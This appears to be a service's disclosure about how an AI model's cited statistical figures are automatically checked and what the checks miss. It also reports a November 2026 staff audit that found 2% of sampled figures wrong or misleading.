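> Our software compares each marked figure with the record it cites and repeats any calculation, such as a change between two years. We withhold figures that fail. The software does not check whether the assistant chose the right record, interpreted your question correctly or left out something important. It also does not check explanations, such as why unemployment rose, or look for mistakes in the database. The assistant sometimes confuses youth unemployment with the general rate, so it helps to read the description under each figure. In November 2026, our staff reviewed 300 marked figures, chosen at random from those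 users received. Six (2%) were wrong or misleading: three used the wrong record, two had false wording around them, and one did not answer the question. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from 0.9% to 4.3%. An answer with many figures is more likely to contain an error. That month, the assistant gave at least one marked figure in response to 82% of questions.
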